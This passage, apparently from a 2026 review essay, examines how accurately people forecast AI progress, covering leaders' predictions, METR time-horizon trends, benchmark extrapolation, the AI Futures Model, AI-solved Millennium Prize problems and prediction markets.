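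- Among the harder tasks, only the mathematics paper was in doubt. AI was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, and had not matched top players at the card game *Slay the Spire 2*.

Cotra felt that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but the number reached doesn't show this. Her probabilities imply about five successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if they were spread evenly over the year. Between two and four had occurred by then, depending on how one counts the doubtful cases. Her impression comes mainly from mathematics, where AI was far ahead of her forecast, and from the time horizon.

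### Company leaders

In an October 2026 review, Todd found that leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much progress over the previous 18 months, while nearly every other group had expected too little. Many people discount the leaders' predictions because they have a commercial interest in making progress sound fast, but Todd wrote that anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". Three well-known claims give a rough test of this.

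In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in 12 months. The deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026. In October 2025 Amodei said that the first claim had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. By his own account, then, he was at most about a month late if "the code" meant Anthropic's own. He was wrong if it meant the world's code, and there is no agreed measure that would show when that claim became true.

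The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much work it replaces, because people still decide what to build, give the instructions and check the result. A month after Amodei's second deadline, the AI Futures Project's writers still gave median dates of 2028 and 2030 for an automated coder.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium Prize problem, and that it would take "a year or year and a half". The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes. His estimate allowed until July 2026, and OpenAI produced a solution that September. He was therefore two months off about when AI would help solve the problem, but his prediction about his own company's project did not come true.

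In March 2024, Elon Musk claimed that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" by the end of 2025. Taylor's verdict of "mostly false" has held up since the deadline. In November 2026, even Lifland and colleagues still placed AI that beats top experts at virtually every task in the future.

| Claim | Time the leader gave | Time it took | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code (at Anthropic) | 3–6 months | At most 7 months | At most 1.2–2.3 |
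| Hassabis: a Millennium Prize problem | 12–18 months | 20 months | 1.1–1.7 |
| Musk: smarter than any single human | 21 months | Not yet after 32 months | More than 1.5 |

Todd's rule allows a ratio of up to 3, so none of these cases contradicts it. Musk's claim is a very weak test, though, because the rule gives it until the middle of 2029. The first two cases support Todd only if they are read in the speaker's favour. They suggest that leaders have been slightly early about specific technical results that their own companies were working on. Musk's claim was much broader and has still not come true.

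Sceptics also made wrong predictions. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said the world was "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the Millennium problems. The next month Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd counts Schmidt among the few who were right.

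## Does extending the trend line beat human judgement?

A forecaster can also extend a line through past measurements instead of relying on judgement. In the XPT, individual participants did not beat the forecast that the current trend would continue, though most of those questions were not about AI. The pace of AI progress has changed, so a forecaster must first choose which period's trend to extend.

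### Exponential growth and S-curves

A quantity with no maximum, such as METR's time horizon, can grow exponentially, which means that it doubles in a fixed time d. If its value is H₀ today, its value after time t is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and estimated that it doubled about every seven months. METR found that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. It did not use a curve that levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and tiny changes in the data would have greatly changed the estimated ceiling.

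A benchmark score can't double for ever, because it stops at 100%. Forecasters therefore often convert a score p, written as a fraction, into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

They then assume that the log-odds rise in a straight line, so the score follows an S-curve. On the log-odds scale, going from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71 and going from 10% to 20% is 0.81, but going from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he didn't appreciate this.

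Suppose a score rises from 2% to 10% in a year. Extending a straight line through the scores gives 18% after one more year and 26% after two, while extending one through the log-odds gives 38% and 77%.

The accuracy of an extended trend line depends heavily on which points the forecaster uses. On FrontierMath, the best score was about 2% late in 2024 and 19% in April 2025. A log-odds line through those two points reaches 97% by December 2025, when the actual score was about 41%. The line was too steep because it treated four months that included one big jump as the normal pace. LEAP's experts, with a median of 31%, came much closer. But a line from the 2% to December's 41% reaches about 90% by September 2026, when the best score was 94%.

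### LEAP's question about the time horizon

In spring 2026, LEAP asked participants to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The organisers gave a starting value of 1.5 hours on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

There are 8.4 months between 20 April and the end of the year. Doubling every seven months would give 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7), or about 3.4 hours, the same as the experts' median. Doubling every four months would give 6.4 hours. The faster rate was already public, since METR had estimated in January that the horizon had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023.

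On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That is more than a doubling in 18 days, but the 18 days separate two publications and say little about the underlying speed. They do show how sensitive an extrapolation is to its starting point:

| Starting point | End of 2026, doubling every 7 months | End of 2026, doubling every 4 months |
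|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours on 20 April | 3.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 3.1 hours on 8 May | 6.7 hours | 12 hours |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

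If the working week is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon would be roughly seven hours, assuming its 50% horizon is 5.5 times its 80% horizon, as GPT-5's was. That fits the four-month line from April and is twice what the seven-month line gives. It is also close to Todd's own forecast on the panel, which was six hours with a range of about five to nine.

The panel's longer-term forecast was slower than either trend line. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Starting from 1.5 hours, even the line that doubles every seven months reaches eight hours in September 2027. The experts' two medians imply that the horizon would double every seven months until December and then only about every three years.

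Some forecasters started from a trend and adjusted it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that she started from the 2019–2025 trend, which implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster, and put her 80th percentile at about 40 hours. Her adjustment was in the right direction but too small.

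Judgement can also overestimate progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025. Such progress might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes.

### Tests of formal methods

Before time horizons existed, researchers tried to predict benchmark scores from the computing power used to train a model. David Owen tested this in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) by extending curves to models trained with ten times as much computing power. For the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the predictions were off by 6 percentage points on average. For individual tasks they were off by 18 points, because some errors cancel out when scores are combined. Newer models also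 use a lot of computing power while answering, so the amount used in training is now a less complete guide to their scores.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models. They then forecast future results with a two-step method, which extends the trend in models' Elo ratings and converts the expected rating into a benchmark score. Elo ratings come from people choosing the better of two models' answers.

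This method's forecast for the best SWE-bench Verified score at the beginning of 2026 was 87%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast was about six points too high. The researchers had warned that it might be too low, because they did not account for the gains from letting models reason for longer. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was 88%, so the formal method and the human forecasters made nearly the same error on this benchmark.

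Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the forecast's error. Forecasters normally set an S-curve's ceiling at 100%, but some of the tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct solutions, so even a perfect system could score lower. If the true ceiling were 93%, scaling the whole curve down would lower the forecast from 87% to 81%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from several benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. It also gives each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. A model's expected score rises along an S-curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and the steepness sets how sharply it rises. The index can compare two models tested on different benchmarks if other models were tested on both, and it can use harder benchmarks to keep measuring progress as easier ones saturate.

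Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has risen nearly twice as fast since about April 2024 as before. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Two newer models have since overtaken it, so the trend-based forecast of about 167 for the end of 2026 may be slightly too low, but it was a reasonable guide to the year.

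The single number does not show differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A forecaster who cares about automated programming would do better to extend the software series than the overall one.

### Where extrapolation breaks down

A change of slope is hard to recognise as it happens. Greenblatt put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Hedging this way was sensible, but it made his forecasts too low.

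The faster trend could also end. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January update, calculated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power and could no longer grow so quickly. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

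The measurements become less reliable as the horizon grows. In January, METR increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, but only from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated. Cotra adds that METR more often has to guess how long people need for the longest tasks. METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

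*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, that would shift the date on which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months. A forecast of the growth rate is therefore safer than a forecast of when AI will pass a given horizon, such as 100 hours.

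The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress through the easier range would look faster even if AI systems were improving at the same rate as before. Outside that range, METR's assumption was close to correct.

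Even with a perfect forecast of the horizon, we would not know what AI can do at work. METR's human testers know little about a project beforehand, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new contractor than for an experienced employee. METR also found that AI systems did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

The November update added tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task had AI models design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Epoch AI ran a similar check with its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects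 of its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. He converted models' scores on the capability index into METR horizons at 80% success. These horizons were 33 times as long as the same models' horizons in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as in Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he got 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

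Part of the larger gap comes from the conversion, which gives 26.7 hours when METR's November results suggest about seven. But seven hours would still be about 35 times OpenAI's figure. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If a tenth were impossible, an AI system would need to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if more than a fifth were, it could never reach 80%. Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the measured horizon, although the AI system would still be failing at much of what people ask it to do.

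### How the AI Futures Model turns trends into dates

The writers of *AI 2027* use a computer model to get from such trends to dates. Its main quantity is effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with the efficiency of the algorithms. The model works in four steps:

1. It projects effective compute from the expected growth in chips, research staff and better algorithms.
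2. It estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need, and when a company will have that much.
3. As AI does more of the coding and research, the model speeds up the improvement in algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster.
4. It repeats the calculation many times with different assumptions, which gives a probability for each date.

The second step originally relied on METR's 80% time horizon. The step's result depends on how long a horizon an automated coder needs and whether each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows a simplified calculation that starts from a horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026, counts a year as 2,000 working hours and leaves out the third step.

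| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4 months | First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | October 2029 | July 2028 |
| 3 years | April 2030 | September 2028 |
| 125 years | Early 2032 | Early 2029 |

In April 2026, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need a horizon of one year. A few months earlier, Lifland had estimated about 125 years. This difference moves the forecast date by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by about seven months if each doubling takes less time than the last, because the horizon then reaches infinity after 40 months whatever the requirement is.

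Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon is enough, or whether any finite horizon is. In August they added two other ways to carry out the second step. One uses uplift. The other uses the leading company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capability index, and requires guessing how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, but he had chosen the assumptions for all three, and the writers admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

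The assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last drew the most detailed criticism when the AI Futures Project presented the model. A physicist objected that a finite machine can't have an infinite time horizon. He argued that AI would be superhuman once its horizon exceeded what one person can do in a career, perhaps ten years of actual programming, and that ordinary exponential growth would be enough to reach that point.

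The writers replied that the horizon compares AI with people. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, no task is long enough for people to catch up, so the horizon is infinite by definition. They added that anyone who disagrees can set the model to a constant doubling time and a lower requirement.

The reply deals with the definition, but it doesn't show that each doubling is already taking less time than the last. That pattern would produce the fall in doubling time from 210 days to about 110, but a single change of slope around 2024 could produce much of it too, especially as METR has changed its tasks along the way. *AI 2027* included a curve with successively shorter doublings that reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, as a commenter pointed out in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. METR did not measure an 80% horizon of even three hours until May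 2026.

Another reader argued that METR tests AI systems with basic software tools, so better tools would let the same models handle longer tasks. The writers agreed that this could justify a somewhat lower requirement. They had left out the effect of better tools because they didn't expect it to matter much. They also noted that METR had since tested other tools.

A third reader asked whether anyone could test the model before 2031. A test came in November, when METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was far above what was likely under the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in the model but reached no strong conclusions. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

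The writers adjust the model's forecasts using their own judgement. When their colleague Brendan Halstead used the model in August, it gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% to allow for factors the model leaves out. Lifland also distrusted an earlier model, which predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, and gave 2030 as his own median. In August he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate than the earlier model's date, though by November he expected an even more capable system in 2027.

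## Why were most forecasts too slow, and where were they too fast?

Forecasters have underestimated what AI can do more often than they have overestimated it. People have proposed several explanations, each of which implies a different pattern of errors, so we can partly test them against past forecasts. The largest errors were in mathematics.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

The table compares the proofs of autumn 2026 with four forecasts of when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or one of similar standing. The last column assumes the chance of a solution is the same every year and that Todd made his forecast in late 2025.

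| Forecaster | Forecast | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 60% by 2040 | 6% |
| Todd | 7% by the end of 2027 | 3% |
| Top human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | 5% by the end of 2026 | 10% |

The 5% forecast, which Alexander reports, is the lowest of the four probabilities but implies the fastest progress, because it covered only about six months. LEAP's question is not quite comparable with the others. A yes is more likely because substantial help from AI also counts, but it would come later because the question requires recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving more than 81% by 2040 and another quarter giving less than 30%.

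On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by finding a singularity, a point at which the equations for fluid flow break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents running on a model unavailable to the public. The agents worked for 88 hours at an estimated cost of at least $10 million, ten times the prize, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

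In the summer, outsiders could not have known how good the unreleased model was or how much OpenAI would spend. But they had some warning, because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions by August.

OpenAI's later results needed far less computing power. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each of the results OpenAI released in October cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems and reported results on 372. It counted 63% of those as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems it tried.

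Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Mathematicians were surprised too. Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had thought one of the October results was "complete science fiction". In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration, published on Tao's blog (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026), that describes a dramatic improvement in the mathematical abilities of language models "over the last few months".

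### Straight lines, old trends and expected slowdowns

A common explanation for slow forecasts is that people expect linear growth when growth is exponential, and Todd blames some of his own errors on a version of this mistake. But LEAP's experts expected progress on FrontierMath to be slower than linear. Their medians imply a gain of 18 percentage points a year until the end of 2025, 12 a year until the end of 2027 and 7 a year after that.

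The slowdown is clearer in log-odds, where the same medians imply a speed of 1.0 a year at first, then 0.5, then 0.3. The actual speed was about 1.6 a year until December 2025 and about 4 a year from then until September 2026. The panel's later forecasts of METR's time horizon also implied a sharp slowdown after the first year.

Some of this may be reasonable caution. Someone who sees a one-in-three chance that progress will stall should give a median below the trend, and the gap should widen with time. But the experts' medians for FrontierMath were already falling behind within three years.

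Revenue forecasts were too low for a different reason. Epoch AI read the explanations that 33 respondents to the AI Digest survey for 2025 gave for their revenue forecasts. Many had correctly assumed exponential growth, but they expected revenue to multiply by two to three in a year, and it multiplied by 4.8. Todd made a similar mistake when he set his forecasts halfway between the old trend in AI capabilities and the new one. He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

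Participants in the XPT in 2022 also expected slow growth in the resources that drive AI progress. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with the assumptions in a model by Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending on training to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI assumed 34% to 91%. Over four years, spending would multiply by at most 1.5 at the superforecasters' rates and by at least 3.2 at Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's figures are assumptions too, but anyone who expected spending to grow so slowly would also have expected benchmark scores to rise slowly.

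### Habits from geopolitics and out-of-date knowledge

Superforecasters may have been too cautious about AI because they carried over a habit from geopolitics, where "no change" is usually a good forecast. If so, they should have done worse than experts on AI and better on technologies that advanced slowly. In the XPT, superforecasters were indeed further off than experts on all four AI questions but closer on hydrogen and carbon capture.

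The habit can't explain the whole error, because AI researchers with no background in geopolitics were also too slow. The gap between superforecasters and experts may be shrinking. In spring 2026 their median forecasts for the time horizon at the end of the year were almost the same.

Another explanation is that many forecasters knew little about current AI systems. Superforecasters in the XPT expected companies to spend $35 million on the largest training run in 2024, but Epoch AI put the 2023 figure at $60 million. The participants in the biosecurity study who expected AI to reach a threshold in 2030, when it did so in 2025, may have made the same kind of mistake. By contrast, respondents to the AI Digest survey, most of whom followed AI news closely, forecast most benchmarks well.

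However, people who knew current systems well still missed the largest surprises. Todd and Cotra follow AI for a living, and both underestimated progress in mathematics. A low forecast also does not always mean that the forecaster underestimated AI. On the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, Epoch AI found that some respondents stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, which could suggest that their models were dangerous. This second group was wrong about what companies would publish, but may not have underestimated the models' abilities.

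### A few surprises counted many times

Many of the misses may come from a few events. The most important was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of them, o3, passed the AI Digest survey's early FrontierMath forecasts a year ahead of time. Reasoning models also improved at programming and science, so anyone who had not expected them would have forecast progress that was too slow on several benchmarks at once.

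Reasoning models can't explain the earlier misses, though. Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated the 2022 score on the MATH benchmark, more than two years before o3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes another early jump, when language models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Overall performance can improve steadily while a particular ability jumps, so a forecaster who is right about the general trend can still be badly wrong about a single test. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

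### Does the pattern need an explanation?

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" but reports that some experts see no problem to explain. Good forecasters are sometimes wrong, and on closely related questions they will be wrong together. Suppose there were only three independent surprises: language models in 2022, reasoning models in late 2024 and research mathematics in 2026. Unbiased forecasters would have an even chance of being too slow each time, and so a one-in-eight chance of being too slow all three times.

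If solutions to the Millennium problems, for example, arrived independently at the rate implied by the 5% forecast, the chance of two or more in six months would be only about one in 800. But a forecaster could reasonably have given a 5% chance that AI would reach the necessary level in 2026 and expected several problems to be solved if it did. All the autumn's proofs would then count as a single miss on an event given a 5% chance.

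The apparent bias also depends on when the forecasts are checked. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared forecasts of 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers with what had happened, and judged them "just right" overall.

Revisions are another way to test for bias, because unbiased forecasters who expected to move their forecasts in a particular direction would already have done so. The surveyed researchers' date for AI that can do every task hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, and then moved earlier by 13 years. *AI 2027*'s forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. A persistent bias towards slow progress would have led to repeated moves to earlier dates, and neither set of forecasts shows that pattern.

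Bad luck on a few related questions could therefore explain much of the record, but not why LEAP's panel predicted that benchmark progress would slow. Anyone could have seen this prediction in the forecasts before the results came in. The panel had some reasons for caution, but recent scores had not shown a slowdown.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated the best 2025 score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Some argued that companies were optimising their models for it, and others that scores rise fastest in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI considered these arguments broadly right but could not fully explain why the best score was only 80.9%. It doubted that flawed problems had capped the score at 80%, because they probably make up only 5–10% of the benchmark.

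Epoch AI's tests suggest that the forecast was ambitious. Together, the models Epoch had run had solved 87% of the problems, counting each problem that at least one model solved. For the median forecast of 88% to be right, a single model had to solve slightly more than all of them combined.

Forecasting in log-odds would not have prevented this error, because benchmark scores rise at different speeds on that scale too. During 2025 the best FrontierMath score rose by about 3.5 in log-odds, from 2% to 40.7%, while the SWE-bench Verified score rose by about 1.2, from 55% to 80.9%.

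Researchers were also too optimistic about robots. In 2016 they expected laundry folding to be feasible by about 2022, but Asterisk's review listed it as still beyond AI, along with the video game *Angry Birds*. A plausible reason for the contrast with mathematics is that a computer can check millions of proofs quickly, while a robot has to practise on real clothes or in an imperfect simulation.

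### Do people overestimate the social effects of AI?

Public concern about AI rose much less in 2025 than respondents to the AI Digest survey expected. Some respondents with the highest forecasts expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a leading political issue within the year. Epoch AI suspects many others simply chose a round number such as 1% or 2%.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees a wider pattern in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like*, which predicted AI's technical development better than its social effects. Kokotajlo correctly expected language models to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then to act as agents. He also expected a large surge in AI propaganda, AI that changed people's political views, and an internet split along ideological lines. By his own account he was mostly wrong about propaganda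 and probably wrong about persuasion, and the internet did not split in that way.

Nardo argues that technical progress is easier to predict than politics or culture because it has trend lines that forecasters can extend. This is plausible, but a story without probabilities is weak evidence, and Nardo relies partly on Kokotajlo's self-assessment.

Forecasters have underestimated some of AI's effects on society, most clearly revenue. The AI Digest respondents expected more progress than almost any other group, but their median revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure. They also underestimated how soon models could give non-experts meaningful help with biological and chemical weapons. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026.

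Forecasters have therefore both overestimated and underestimated social effects, while most of the AI Digest survey's benchmark forecasts were fairly close. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on real-world effects than on benchmarks. Revenue may also respond faster than opinion or law, because a company can start paying for a useful AI system without waiting for others to change their minds.

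### What short-run accuracy says about long-run forecasts

In the XPT, forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk, so it can't be used to decide which of those estimates to trust. There is also little direct evidence on long-range forecasting. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed past attempts to forecast ten years or more ahead and found it hard to learn much from them, because many were too vague to judge, few included probabilities, and there was usually no baseline for comparison.

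Websites that collect forecasts have better data, though mostly over shorter periods. The blogger niplav analysed forecasts on Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where people record their own predictions. Forecasts on any one question became more accurate as its resolution date approached, but comparing different questions gave no such clear result. A question about the distant future can be easier than one about next month. Someone who gives 1% to an unlikely event in 2040 will probably get a better Brier score than someone who gives 50% to a close election next week.

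Questions that take years to resolve are also missing from early reviews. The Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed had 111 questions, which ran for between six months and more than six years. By June 2023, only 69 had resolved unambiguously, and the longest ones could not yet have been included in the analysis.

For quantities that grow exponentially, a small short-run error can become a very large long-run one. Suppose a forecaster thinks that METR's time horizon doubles every seven months when it really doubles every four:

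| Time ahead | Growth the forecaster expects | Actual growth | Actual value ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 11 times | 64 times | 5.9 |
| 5 years | 380 times | 33,000 times | 86 |

A forecast that assumes the wrong doubling time is useless after five years, but after six months the error is too small to distinguish from uncertainty in the measurements. METR's upper estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was more than 12 times its lower one.

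Forecasts of dates are less sensitive to this mistake. The forecaster would expect a 16-fold increase to take 28 months instead of 16, and a 256-fold increase to take 56 months instead of 32. In both cases the expected wait is 1.75 times the actual one.

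## Do prediction markets and bets give good forecasts about AI?

There is little evidence on whether prediction markets forecast AI well, and some markets are decided by a different question from the one in their title. In theory, market prices should be good forecasts, because traders lose money if they forecast badly and anyone who thinks a price is wrong can profit by correcting it.

### How a price becomes a probability

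On Polymarket, one of the largest prediction market platforms, people trade "yes" and "no" shares in an event, and each share in the correct outcome pays $1. At one point, a "yes" share in *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* cost 22¢, which implied a 22% chance that an AI would win gold at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

Suppose a trader thinks the chance is 30%. A "yes" share is worth 30¢ to her on average, so she expects to make 8¢ on each one she buys at 22¢, and her buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 15% buys "no" shares at 78¢, which pushes the "yes" price down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, so people who bet more have more influence on it.

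Prices are a worse guide to distant events, because the platform holds traders' money until the question resolves. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, $1 in ten years is worth only 61¢ to them today (1 ÷ 1.05¹⁰). For an event with a 90% chance, a "yes" share that pays out in ten years is then worth 55¢ (0.90 × 61¢), and a "no" share is worth 6¢. The two shares together cost $1, because one of them is certain to pay $1, so "no" costs less than 6¢ only when "yes" costs more than 94¢. Traders will therefore buy "yes" below 55¢ and "no" when "yes" is above 94¢, but they gain nothing by correcting a price in between.

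| True chance | Years until payment | Range of "yes" prices that nobody gains by correcting |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 55¢ to 94¢ |
| 50% | 10 | 31¢ to 69¢ |
| 2% | 10 | 1¢ to 40¢ |
| 2% | 1 | 2¢ to 7¢ |

The distortion can be largest for unlikely events. A ten-year question about an AI catastrophe could trade at 40¢ even if the true chance were 2%. A platform could remove the distortion by paying interest on the money it holds.

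In 2022, the play-money site Manifold had a market on whether AI would win math Olympiad gold by 2025. One trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40% but complained that the bet would lock up their money for years, according to the comments on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). To address this, Manifold was considering interest-free loans and extra markets on what the price would be a few weeks later.

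### What people trade on

*Mantic Monday: The Monkey's Paw Curls* (2026) reports that trading on prediction markets has grown from millions to billions of dollars a month. Sport accounts for 37% of trading on Polymarket and 81% on Kalshi, its US-based rival.

AI markets are much smaller. A common question is which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month. The October 2025 version attracted $4.7 million in trades, according to Accrue, a site that lists markets. About $1.1 million of that was on Microsoft, whose chance ended at 0%. Some of this money probably came from people buying near-certain "no" shares for a small return, so high trading volume doesn't mean many people researched the question.

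Markets on benchmark scores can be tiny. In a Polymarket market on whether one of Anthropic's Claude models would score at least 55% on Humanity's Last Exam by 30 June 2026, five trades at just under 3¢ totaled about $2. At that volume, one person with $50 could probably move the price a lot.

Nobody seems to have published a calibration study of the AI questions on Polymarket or Kalshi. On the Olympiad question, Manifold's price of 40% in early 2022 gives a Brier score of 0.36, far better than the 0.84 and 0.95 of the XPT's experts and superforecasters, who forecast later that year. But this is a single question, and one commenter noted that the market behaved oddly at first. At one point in 2025, the price on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was still only 45%, although AI had reached the silver-medal standard the previous July.

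Trading profits are also indirect evidence that some prices are wrong. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that a company founder's AI system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Nobody could do that if the prices were accurate, though the profits may not have come from questions about AI.

### Traders who already know the answer

In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, The Information reported. In February 2026 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes *WIRED*'s report of 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events. OpenAI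 did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 77 were insiders' bets.

According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information because those people's trades add a "signal". *Mantic Monday* also says that insider trading makes prices more accurate, though it is bad for other traders.

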